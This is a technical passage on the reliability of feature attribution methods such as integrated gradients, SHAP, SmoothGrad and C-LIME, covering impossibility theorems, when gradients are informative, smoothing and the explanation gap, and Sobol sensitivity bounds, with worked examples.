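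Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested how much this choice matters. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, giving values from −1 to 0, and built a second network with first-layer biases adjusted to cancel the shift. A first-layer unit computes w·x + b, so changing its bias to b − w·m exactly cancels the effect of adding a constant m to the input. The two networks have the same weights and produce the same predictions and gradients for corresponding images.

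The two networks had identical plain gradient maps but different gradient × input maps. Integrated gradients gave different maps when the baseline was all zeros, which means black in the first encoding and white in the second. The maps agreed when the baseline was the darkest pixel value. Kindermans and colleagues then added a picture of a checkered box to every image, again with a matching change of bias. Integrated gradients failed with every baseline they tried, and the checkered pattern appeared in the map of the digit.

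Integrated gradients gives the same scores if the same m is added to the baseline as to the input, so the formula is not at fault. Rules for choosing a baseline, such as "use zero" or "use the darkest value", fail the test because they depend on how someone encoded the data. Few people add checkered boxes to their images, but subtracting an average is common. Suppose the lender records income as the difference from an average of 30,000 dollars. The applicant's 20,000 dollars becomes −1, and with a baseline of zero the contribution of income to her score changes from 6 to −3. Both numbers are correct, but the first is relative to a person with no income and the second to a person with the average income, so a map or table of scores needs to state what its baseline represents.

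### How close the axioms come to gradient × input

Completeness, Linearity and Dummy already determine much of the answer once someone has chosen a baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, proved that for smooth models any method satisfying the three is a modification of gradient × input. The argument is short. Around any point x0, Taylor's theorem splits f into a constant, a linear part and a remainder R that depends on the second derivatives. By Linearity, the scores of f are the sum of the scores of the pieces. The linear part is itself a sum of functions of one feature each. For each of these, Dummy gives zero to every other feature, and Completeness then gives the remaining one the whole change. The result is

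score of feature i = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x0) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) + score of feature i for R.

The first term is gradient × input, with the input measured relative to the baseline. If f is linear, R is zero and all such methods give the same attributions.

To bound the second term, Taimeskhanov and Garreau scale the features to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the attribution is Lipschitz in the model. This means that if two models' outputs never differ by more than c, their scores differ by at most L·c, for a fixed number L. The scores of R then have a total length of at most

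L·d·M/2,

where M is the greatest curvature of f and d is the number of features.

The Shapley value meets the extra assumption because it only averages differences between outputs, but integrated gradients does not. A counterexample is f = (1/n)·sin(n·(x1 − x2)) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). On the straight path between these points, x1 equals x2, so the partial derivatives are always 1 and −1, and the scores are (1, −1) for every n. But the absolute value of f never exceeds 1/n, so f approaches a model that always outputs zero as n grows. No L therefore satisfies the assumption, and the theorem as stated does not cover integrated gradients, the best-known gradient method of this class.

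A similar bound holds for integrated gradients. The partial derivative changes by at most M per unit of distance along the path, so IGᵢ differs from ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) by at most ½·M·|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|·‖x − x′‖. For x1·x2 at (1, 2), the bound for x1 is 1.12, and the actual difference is 1.

If a model is nearly linear between baseline and input, the choice among complete and linear methods makes little difference, and gradient × input requires the least computation. Taimeskhanov and Garreau add that known faults of gradient × input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector, may extend to the whole class. That inference depends on how tight the bound is, and the bound is loose for a function with many features or with strong curvature, like the rippled one.

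Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that Completeness and Dummy are too restrictive, and keep only Linearity. They choose scores for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then build other models as sums of these functions. In two dimensions, their simplest choice scores x1 by the average output over all values of x2, with x1 held at its actual value. Without Dummy, a feature that doesn't affect the output can still get a nonzero score. For example, if f(x1, x2) = x1, this formula gives x2 a score of 1/2.

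### What a complete score cannot reveal

People usually want a feature's share of a change so they can learn what would happen if the feature were different. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether complete and linear scores can be used to predict this. One task they studied is algorithmic recourse, which here means deciding whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature to get a better result. Another is checking for spurious features, for example by testing whether a network that diagnoses X-rays responds to a watermark.

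They treat the task as a hypothesis test. The user knows that, within a distance δ of the feature's present value, the model behaves in one of two ways, for example rising or falling, and must decide which from the scores alone. Specificity is the lowest probability of a right answer over all models of the first type. Sensitivity (unrelated to the axioms of that name) is the lowest over all models of the second. Any strategy that ignores the model has a specificity and a sensitivity that add up to 1. For example, tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always giving the same answer gives 1 for one and 0 for the other.

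The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline, which may be a single input or a distribution of inputs, must have some weight outside the interval of width 2δ around the feature's value. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain every function that behaves in the specified way inside the interval and consists of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. Under these assumptions, for any complete and linear method and any way of using its scores,

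specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the input is x = 1, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as x increases from 0.8 to 1.2.

- Model A is f(x) = x.
- Model B climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, and from there on is f(x) = 2 − x.
- Model C is f(x) = 2 − x everywhere.

Completeness fixes each score at f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. A and B have the same score even though A rises around the input and B falls. The scores of B and C have opposite signs, although the two functions are identical around the input. The general proof extends this to any pair of behaviours by keeping the model fixed near the input and changing it further away until the score takes the desired value. With more features, the model can be chosen to depend on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem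 to this case.

The gradient at x = 1 separates A from B, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. Integrated gradients and SHAP can fail even at this task, because their scores also depend on the model's behaviour near the baseline. Completeness causes this failure for questions about the model near the input, although it is commonly thought to make scores more trustworthy. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that inferred from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival, but a score of zero from a complete method does not support that inference.

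"No better than guessing" describes the worst case. One pair of models like A and B is enough to break the guarantee, even if training rarely produces such models. Bilodeau and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence that the problem is more general. They took the models f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and proved that under a mild condition on the baseline, a complete and linear score at x = 1 has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. That error rate is high for such simple models, though still better than guessing.

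They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the model's response with the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on the images all the methods did about as well as guessing. The tabular results support the theorem's diagnosis. The image results are harder to interpret because the features were single pixels and methods without completeness also failed, so something other than completeness must have contributed.

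### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task precisely and then evaluate the model at the inputs that the task concerns. Suppose the question is whether a feature can move the output by at least ε when it changes by up to δ, or has no effect at all, and suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature. If the output does move by ε at some value, it cannot return to its old level within a distance of ε/L on either side. A randomly chosen value thus reveals the effect with a probability of about 2ε/(L·δ), and n independent choices have

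specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%.

The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels of a watermark would take roughly 20,000 evaluations for a sensitivity above 90%. By the same estimate, 20 pixels would take about 200 million. Direct queries therefore suit testing a specific suspicion about a few features, but can't produce a map of a whole photograph with the same guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues present them as a starting point, and note that more efficient methods exist but lack proofs of which tasks they solve.

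One reply came from *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on networks that assign scores to groups of features. It contrasts the complex functions it attributes to Bilodeau and colleagues with its own impossibility result, which needs only a simple function with one group of correlated features. This overstates the difference, since models A, B and C are simple too. Bilodeau and colleagues require a rich class of models that the user cannot rule out, but the individual models need not be complex. The paper also objects that they suggest no better kind of attribution, and it proposes scoring the group as a whole. For x1·x2, that would give the change of 2 to the pair, undivided. This removes the need for an arbitrary split, but grouping cannot tell A and B apart, because they have only one feature.

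## What a gradient says about the function nearby

The impossibility theorem for complete scores does not cover the plain gradient, because the gradient depends only on how the function behaves close to the input. But the gradient doesn't show how far from the input that behavior continues. Suppose a user learns that a model's output at the origin is 0 and that its gradient there is (2, 10). Both the rippled function, 2·x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2), and the linear function 2·x1 + 10·x2 fit this description. At the input (0, 1), the rippled function gives 0.008 and the linear one gives 10. Since the two functions have the same value and gradient at the origin, anything the user concludes about the output at (0, 1) must rest partly on what they already knew about the model.

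### A definition of an informative explanation

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) builds this prior knowledge into a definition. The user starts with a set F of functions the model could be, such as all decision trees of depth 3 or all differentiable functions. Learning the prediction f(x0) rules out the functions in F that give a different output at x0. Seeing the explanation then rules out any remaining function that would have a different explanation at x0.

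An explanation is trivial if it rules out no functions beyond those the prediction already rules out, and non-trivial otherwise. For example, repeating the prediction is perfectly faithful to the model but trivial. Naming the largest coordinate of x0 is also trivial, because it does not depend on the model.

An explanation can rule out a function without being informative. A decision tree's output is constant between its cuts, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. A zero gradient at x0 rules out the trees that have a cut exactly through x0, but for each of those, a tree with the cut moved slightly to one side is still a candidate. The user has learned almost nothing about the tree. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if the functions that remain form a strictly less complex set than before.

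Their measure of complexity is the Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw n inputs at random and toss a coin for each to choose a label sᵢ of +1 or −1. Then look for the function in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels, and average its score over many repetitions:

Rₙ(F) = average of [ max over g in F of (1/n) · Σᵢ sᵢ·g(xᵢ) ].

A set with only one function has a complexity of zero, because that function's outputs agree with random labels no better than chance. If all outputs lie between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most 1, and a set reaches 1 if it contains a perfect fit for every possible labeling.

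Suppose a single feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and n = 1. Suppose also that the user knows the model is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1, and that f(0) = 0. For an input x and a label of either sign, the best line scores |x|, which averages 1/2. Revealing the gradient at 0 leaves only one line, so the complexity falls from 1/2 to 0. Now suppose the user knows only that the model is differentiable and has outputs between −1 and 1. For any x other than 0, some such function passes through the origin with the required slope and still reaches the label at x, so the complexity is 1 both before and after the user sees the gradient.

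### When the gradient is informative

Günther and colleagues proved the following results for inputs drawn from a bounded region, with positive density throughout the region. Each result holds for every function in the set, every x0 in the interior of the region and every n.

| What the user knows about the model | Is the gradient informative? |
|---|---|
| Linear, with bounded coefficients | Yes |
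| Differentiable, and within ε of such a linear function everywhere | No |
| Differentiable, with outputs between −1 and 1 | No |
| A polynomial of any degree, with outputs between −1 and 1 | No |
| A polynomial of limited degree, with bounded coefficients | Yes |
| Differentiable, with a bounded gradient that changes slowly | Yes |

For linear functions, the value and gradient at one point determine the whole function. In the second row, the function can have tiny wiggles around a line, like those of the rippled function, and these are enough to make the gradient uninformative however small ε is. Bounding the size of the gradient does not help unless the gradient also changes slowly, by at most some fixed K per unit of distance.

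The negative results for differentiable functions come from a local edit around x0. Given n random inputs with random labels, let g be any function that gives the right prediction at x0. With probability 1, none of the inputs is exactly x0, so some ball around x0 contains none of them. The edit replaces g with f inside a ball of half that radius and joins the two functions smoothly in the shell between. The edited function has the same gradient as f at x0, so the explanation does not rule it out. It also has the same values as g at all n inputs, so it fits the labels equally well. The complexity therefore cannot fall, because for every function that the gradient rules out, another remains that fits the labels equally well.

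The edit requires the function to turn sharply within a tiny ball, which is impossible if the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance. In that case the Taylor bound given earlier holds around x0, so a step in the direction of the gradient is certain to raise the output if it is shorter than 2·‖∇f(x0)‖/K. Günther and colleagues use this uphill region in their proof. There is some chance that all n inputs fall into it and all n labels come out as −1. Every function with the right gradient rises there and fits these labels badly. The mirror image 2·f(x0) − f(x) has the same prediction at x0 but falls there, so it fits them better. Seeing the gradient rules out the mirror image, and so the complexity drops. (If the gradient at x0 is zero, a similar argument compares f with a function that has a non-zero gradient.)

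The distance 2·‖∇f(x0)‖/K roughly indicates how far from x0 the gradient is informative about f. It is unlimited for the loan applicant's linear score. For sigmoid(2·x1), K is about 0.385, so the distance is 2.6 at x1 = 0 but only 0.0005 at x1 = 5, where the curve is almost flat. The distance is 0.002 for the rippled function at the origin.

### How much the verdicts depend on prior knowledge

The same gradient of the same function can be informative to one user and uninformative to another. A user who knows that the model has the form a·x1 + b·sin(1000·x2) can work out from the gradient (2, 10) that a = 2 and b = 0.01, and therefore knows the output everywhere. A user who knows only that the model stays within 0.02 of some linear function learns nothing useful from the same gradient. Günther and colleagues accept this dependence, since whether a user learns something new from an explanation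 must depend on what the user knew before. The claim that "gradients are not informative" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the set F.

Their conclusions are sometimes stronger than the theorems. They write that unless the developer asserts that the decision function is simple or the explanation is locally stable, "one cannot deduce any tangible information from these explanations". This is true for a user who knows only that the model is differentiable and bounded, but users of a trained network know more. The network's architecture, its training data and the usual behaviour of such networks all restrict what the function could be, though nobody can express this restriction as a neat set F. In the tests on tabular data described earlier, the plain gradient predicted the effect of finite changes much better than guessing on some datasets, which it couldn't have done if trained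 models were as irregular as the edited functions in the proof. The same tests on images found no such advantage.

The positive verdicts are also weak because any drop in complexity counts, however small. The rippled function belongs to the set of functions with gradients no longer than 11 and K = 10,000, so its gradient at the origin counts as informative with respect to that set. Yet a K that large puts almost no limit on the output at a distance of 1. Günther and colleagues note that the theory does not yet establish which values of K make a gradient useful in practice, between K = 0 for linear functions and unlimited K for the full set of differentiable functions.

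The definition also counts an explanation as useful only if it reduces uncertainty about which function the model is. A developer who has the network's weights has no such uncertainty. For her, F contains a single function, and every explanation is trivial. She may still want a saliency map to help her understand what a hundred million weights do, but a definition based on sets of candidate functions does not measure understanding. Günther and colleagues say that their results also apply to developers debugging their own models, but that requires treating the developer as if she did not have the weights.

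They also anticipate the objection that a local explanation should give reasons for one decision and need not reveal anything about the rest of the function. They reply that every method in practical use examines the model at other inputs too, so its result necessarily restricts what the model can do there. The gradient is exact only for an infinitesimal step, so a user who cares about a step of finite size needs to know something about the function nearby.

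Collecting more gradients doesn't solve the problem if the set of functions is too large. The local edit can be made around any finite number of points at once, so a user who knows only that the model is differentiable and bounded learns nothing about the 10,001st loan applicant from the gradients for the first 10,000. Nonlocal methods can fail too. SHAP averages the output over large parts of the input space, but Günther and colleagues proved that it is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The nearest input with a different label is informative even for the set of all differentiable functions, because every closer input must have the same label as the original. However, the exact distance to the decision boundary is much harder to compute than a gradient.

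"Information" has other meanings in this literature. *The Query Channel* (2026) uses Shannon's theory of communication to study methods that query a model on randomly masked inputs. It argues that these methods may fail to recover a simple and valid explanation even if one exists. That limit concerns finding an explanation, whereas Günther and colleagues assume the explanation has been computed perfectly and ask how informative it is.

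### Certifying that the gradient is stable

A developer can supply some of the missing knowledge along with the gradient. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as the gradient at x0 together with two numbers, a radius r and a bound K, such that

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ K·‖x − y‖ for all x and y within a distance r of x0.

This enriched explanation is provably informative for the set of all differentiable functions with bounded gradients, while the gradient alone is not. The certificate rules out the local edit because the edited function would have to turn too sharply inside the ball.

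For sigmoid(2·x1) at x1 = 5, a developer could report a slope of 0.00009 and certify K = 0.00134 within a radius of 1. A user can then conclude that the probability stays above 0.999 for every x1 between 4 and 6. The slope alone would not support this conclusion, because it concerns finite changes. The certificate does not cover x1 = 0, where the probability is 0.5.

A certificate can be valid but too loose to be useful. For example, the rippled function's certificate with r = 1 and K = 10,000 guarantees only that the output at (0, 1) lies between −4,990 and 5,010. A user who has a certificate should therefore also compare ½·K·r² with the changes in output that matter.

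The user also has to establish K. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their gradients jump wherever one piece meets another, and no finite K is valid in a ball that contains such a jump. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are informative for piecewise linear functions if the user knows where the pieces are, but a trained network can have an enormous number of pieces, and no user knows where they are. K is easier to establish for smooth networks, and Günther and colleagues cite work on image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature.

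They are interested in certificates partly for legal reasons, because they doubt that current methods could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act without additional guarantees. The article gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation.

### SmoothGrad as the slope of a smoothed function

Averaging changes the function that the gradient describes. Let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature, and define the smoothed function as the average output over noisy copies of the input:

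f_σ(x) = E[ f(x + ε) ].

Here E denotes the average over the noise. If f has no jumps and its gradient is bounded, one can exchange the derivative and the average:

∇f_σ(x) = E[ ∇f(x + ε) ].

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad with an unlimited number of noisy copies, so SmoothGrad with a finite number gives an unbiased estimate of the slope of f_σ at x.

The rippled function shows what the smoothing does. Averaging leaves 2·x1 unchanged. For the ripple, the addition formula gives

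sin(1000·(x2 + ε)) = sin(1000·x2)·cos(1000·ε) + cos(1000·x2)·sin(1000·ε).

The average of sin(1000·ε) is zero, because positive and negative values of ε are equally likely. The average of cos(1000·ε) is exp(−(1000·σ)²/2), a standard result for Gaussian noise. So

f_σ(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + 0.01·exp(−(1000·σ)²/2)·sin(1000·x2).

At x2 = 0, the slope in x2 is 10·exp(−(1000·σ)²/2).

| Noise σ | Slope in x1 | Slope in x2 |
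|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 9.95 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 6.1 |
| 0.002 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 2 | practically zero |

The ranking of the two features reverses at a σ of about 0.0018. SmoothGrad still ranks x2 first with noise of 0.001, but gives it almost no weight with noise of 0.01. Both rankings are correct, but they apply to changes of different sizes.

These are averages over infinitely many noisy copies. With σ = 0.01, the slope in x2 at a single copy is 10·cos(1000·ε), which varies between −10 and 10 with a standard deviation of about 7.1. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement in their pictures beyond 50 copies, but here an average over 50 copies has a standard error of 1.0. That error is half the slope in x1, although the true averaged slope in x2 is practically zero. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 5,000 copies.

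### The best-fitting line

The slope of a smoothed function still sounds like a fact about derivatives. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that one can obtain the same number without any. They compared SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a version of LIME that draws Gaussian copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear function to the outputs by least squares. If both methods use the same noise, their expected scores are identical:

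score of feature i = cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²,

where a = x + ε is a noisy copy and cov is the covariance.

For one feature, the proof is an integration by parts, known as Stein's lemma. Let φ(ε) be the density of the noise. Its derivative is −(ε/σ²)·φ(ε), so

E[ f′(x + ε) ] = ∫ f′(x + ε)·φ(ε) dε = −∫ f(x + ε)·φ′(ε) dε = E[ ε·f(x + ε) ] / σ².

Since ε has mean zero, the last expression is the covariance of the noise and the output divided by the variance of the noise, which is the slope of a least-squares line. The same steps work for each feature when there are several.

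SmoothGrad scores describe how the output varies over finite changes to the input, which the raw gradient does not. If a feature scores 3, the best linear fit to the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input rises by 3 for each unit increase in that feature. Anyone can test this by running the model on noisy copies, without access to its gradients.

The theorem holds only for functions without jumps, a condition Agarwal and colleagues leave out of its statement. The lender's label is either zero or one, so its gradient is zero at almost every noisy copy, and SmoothGrad gives every feature a score of zero. C-LIME can still detect that applicants with higher incomes are accepted more often.

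The two methods also differ in how many copies they need. Agarwal and colleagues proved a bound for SmoothGrad that grows with (M/e)²·ln(d), where M is the maximum length of the gradient, e the permitted error and d the number of features. Their bound for C-LIME has an additional factor of d. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer copies than the bounds suggest, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

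They also proved that averaged gradients are stable. If the gradient of f is never longer than M, they state that the averaged gradient changes by at most M/(2σ) per unit of distance. The constant 1/2 appears to be too small. For f(x) = |x|, M is 1, but the averaged gradient changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ near zero, and rounding the corner slightly to make f differentiable hardly changes that rate. Applying Stein's lemma to the gradient gives a bound of √(2/π)·M/σ, or about 0.8·M/σ. The theorem's main point still holds, since more noise makes the explanation more stable.

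Averaging thus provides a stability certificate with an unlimited radius, but only for the smoothed function f_σ. If the user also knows f_σ(x0), the Taylor bound limits how far f_σ can deviate from its linear estimate, but not how far f can. Günther and colleagues expect, but don't prove, that many of their results for raw gradients also hold for gradients averaged over small neighbourhoods. A variation on their argument for SHAP suggests that their negative result for differentiable functions also holds for large neighbourhoods. One can change a function in tiny balls around n random inputs so that it fits any labels there. This barely affects the average gradient around x0, and a slight change elsewhere can restore it exactly.

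### Choosing the neighbourhood

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) put these results into a wider framework they call local function approximation. It requires choosing a class of simple functions, a distribution of inputs around x0, and a loss that measures how badly a simple function matches the model on those inputs. The explanation is the function in that class with the smallest average loss.

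C-LIME uses linear functions, Gaussian noise and the squared difference between outputs. SmoothGrad uses the same functions and noise but compares gradients. A linear function has the same gradient w everywhere, so its average loss is

E[ ‖∇f(x0 + ε) − w‖² ].

The w that minimises an average squared distance is the mean, which here is the SmoothGrad score. As the noise shrinks to zero, the score approaches the plain gradient. Integrated gradients and gradient × input also fit the framework, but they scale inputs towards zero instead of adding noise. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM do not fit the framework.

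Han and colleagues then proved a theorem they call "no free lunch". Let D be the smallest worst-case loss that any function in the simple class can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation matches the model in one neighbourhood, its worst loss in some other neighbourhood is at least D. To prove this, they take an input where the explanation's loss is at least D and choose a neighbourhood that contains it. Such an input must exist by the definition of D, so the theorem adds little to that definition. The input may also be so far from x0 that no user would care about it.

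The theorem's practical lesson is that the best explanation is defined only once someone has chosen a neighbourhood, a simple class and a loss. In SmoothGrad, the noise level sets the neighbourhood, so it should match the size of the changes the user wants to understand. A lender who wants to know about income changes of around 5,000 dollars, for example, should choose noise of about that size. Smilkov and colleagues instead chose the noise level that gave the cleanest maps, so the appearance of the explanation determined which neighbourhood it described.

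A line can fit a function poorly even in a suitable neighbourhood. For the anomaly detector sigmoid(x²) at x = 0, the averaged slope is zero for any σ because the slopes on the two sides cancel. The best-fitting line is therefore flat, even though the output depends on x, the only feature.

### The explanation gap

Since SmoothGrad describes f_σ, its scores can be exactly right about the smoothed function and wrong about the model. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, proposed a measure of the difference. If an explanation method in effect replaces f by a surrogate f̃, they define the explanation gap as

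G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx.

The plain gradient has a gap of zero, because it uses no surrogate.

Splitting f into waves of different frequencies explains the effect of smoothing. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave's height by its frequency, so a ripple only 0.01 high with a frequency of 1000 has a slope of up to 10. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which multiplies a wave of frequency ω by exp(−σ²·ω²/2). This leaves low-frequency waves almost unchanged and removes high-frequency ones such as the ripple.

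A large gap is not always a fault, because the gap compares slopes and so includes the loss of a steep ripple even if the ripple hardly affects the output. For the rippled function with σ = 0.01, the squared difference between the two gradients averages 50, nearly as much as the average squared length of the original gradient, which is 54. Yet the smoothed function's output never differs from the model's by more than 0.01, and its slope at the origin predicts the effect of changing either feature by 1 much better than the model's slope does.

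In other cases, smoothing loses useful information. Suppose a lender's model raises the probability of approval from almost 0 to almost 1 within a few days of an applicant's eighteenth birthday. With noise of five years, the smoothed function rises by only 0.08 per year at that age. An applicant who relied on this slope would conclude that waiting a few months makes little difference.

Mehrpanah and colleagues couldn't compute the gap directly for real networks because most methods do not construct their surrogate explicitly. Instead, they estimated it from how grainy the maps are. They replaced the scores in each map with their ranks, computed how much of the map's variation occurs at each spatial frequency, and took the average frequency. Their estimate of the gap is the absolute difference between the average frequencies of the method's map and the plain gradient's map.

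The results are averages over 1,000 images. The table compares an ordinary ReLU network with one that uses a smoothed version of ReLU, both trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. All values are multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Smooth: frequency | Smooth: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
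| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad produced cleaner maps but had the largest gap of the five. On the smooth network, there was little graininess to remove, so the gap almost vanished. The gap varied a lot between networks. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, it was 0.017 for SmoothGrad and 0.130 for Grad-CAM.

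The estimate has a serious weakness, because two very different maps can have the same average frequency. Guided backpropagation has an estimated gap of 0.000 on the smooth network, although it failed the randomisation test described earlier. A small gap therefore does not show that a method is faithful, although a large one does show that the method has altered the gradient's texture.

The smooth network offers a way to get cleaner maps without a surrogate. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced each ReLU by

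softplus(z) = (1/b)·ln(1 + exp(b·z)),

which rounds off the corner of the ReLU and approaches it as b grows. With b = 0.9, the plain gradient's average frequency fell by almost half, and its gap is zero by definition. Such a network also has a gradient that changes continuously, so it is at least possible to certify its stability. Theory and experiment agreed less well for vision transformers, a different type of image network, where the version with ReLU had slightly less grainy gradients than a version with the smoother activation function GELU.

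But the explanation is then faithful to a different classifier, and possibly a worse one. To compare networks of similar accuracy, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training on Imagenette at 60% validation accuracy. Without this limit, the smoother networks were less accurate than the ReLU network, which they attribute to smoother networks being less able to learn high-frequency information.

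## Gradients and the variance of the output

SmoothGrad's scores are slopes of a smoothed function. One can also define a feature's impact without slopes, by drawing inputs at random from a stated distribution and measuring how much of the variance in the output involves that feature. Engineers use this definition for simulations with uncertain inputs, such as flood models where the exact river flow is unknown. Derivatives let them identify, with little computation, the inputs that contribute little to that variance.

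### Dividing the variance

Suppose the features are independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others. Any function f with a finite variance then splits in exactly one way into

f(x) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …,

where f₀ is the average output and every other term averages to zero over each of its own features. The terms fᵢ are the main effects of single features, and the rest are interactions. The product of any two different terms averages to zero, so their variances add up:

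Var(f) = Σᵢ Var(fᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Var(fᵢⱼ) + ….

The total Sobol index Tᵢ of feature i is the share of this sum that comes from terms containing xᵢ, alone or with other features.

If f = 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2 and both features have a standard normal distribution, the three terms already have the required form, and their variances are 4, 1 and 1. So T₁ = (4 + 1)/6 = 5/6 and T₂ = (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. The indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both features.

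Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, give an equivalent formula:

Tᵢ = E[ (f(x) − f(x with xᵢ redrawn))² ] / (2·Var(f)).

The index averages the squared change in output when feature i of a randomly drawn input is replaced by a fresh draw from that feature's distribution. These changes are finite, and the index's meaning does not depend on how it is computed. It measures the size of a feature's effect but not its direction.

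Applying the formula to images takes a lot of computation. The standard way of estimating all d indices takes d + 2 runs of the model per sample, or about 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, but computing all the partial derivatives at an input takes only one backward pass.

### The Poincaré inequality

A function of one feature cannot vary much if its derivative is small. The Poincaré inequality makes this exact. For a function g of one feature,

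Var(g) ≤ C · E[ g′(x)² ],

where the constant C depends on the feature's distribution but not on g. The smallest valid C is σ² for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and (b − a)²/π² for a uniform distribution between a and b.

To apply this to several features, hold all of them fixed except xᵢ. Let g be the output as a function of xᵢ, minus its average over xᵢ. Subtracting the average removes every term that does not contain xᵢ, so g is the sum of the terms that do. Its derivative is still ∂f/∂xᵢ. The inequality bounds the average of g² over xᵢ by Cᵢ times the average of (∂f/∂xᵢ)². Averaging both sides over the other features and dividing by Var(f) gives

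Tᵢ ≤ Cᵢ · νᵢ / Var(f), with νᵢ = E[ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² ].

The average squared derivative νᵢ is called a derivative-based global sensitivity measure. Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009) established the bound for uniform and normal features in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, and Lamboni and colleagues extended it to a wide class of continuous distributions.

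For f = x1 + x2 with standard normal features, both derivatives are 1, both constants are 1 and the variance is 2. The bound for each feature is 1/2, which equals the true index because each feature contributes half of the variance. The bound is also exact for 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2, where ν₁ = 5 and ν₂ = 2. With normal features, it is exact for feature i whenever f is linear in xᵢ with the other features held fixed.

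### SmoothGrad-squared as an upper bound

With unlimited noisy copies, the SmoothGrad-squared score is exactly νᵢ for a normal distribution centred on the input. The usual noise is independent across features, so the bound applies:

Tᵢ(x) ≤ σ² · SG²ᵢ(x) / Var(f(x + ε)).

Tᵢ(x) is the total index for noise around x. The factor σ² and the variance are the same for every feature, so SmoothGrad-squared ranks the features by the upper bounds on their total indices. For the loan applicant's linear score, the bounds are exact. Her scores of 9 for income and 0.25 for debt correspond to 97.3% and 2.7% of the variance, which is the same 36-to-1 ratio.

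SmoothGrad-squared therefore has a proven link to a well-defined target quantity. Researchers in engineering and statistics proved this link eight years before SmoothGrad was published.

### Why a large score proves nothing

The average squared derivative only gives an upper bound on a feature's total index, and the rippled function shows how loose that bound can be. Let f = 2·x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2), with standard normal features. The variance of the first term is 4. The square of a fast sine averages 1/2, so the variance of the second term is 0.0001/2 = 0.00005. The total indices are therefore about 1 for x1 and 0.0000125 for x2. But the average squared derivatives are 4 for x1 and 100/2 = 50 for x2, so ranking the features by derivative puts them in the wrong order. The bound for x2 is 50/4.00005, or about 12.5, which is a million times its true index.

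Whether the order is wrong depends on the size of the noise. The table gives the results for Gaussian noise around the origin.

| Noise σ | SmoothGrad-squared, x1 | SmoothGrad-squared, x2 | Total index of x2 | Upper bound for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4 | 99 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 57 | 0.915 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 50 | 0.111 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 0.0000125 | 12.5 |

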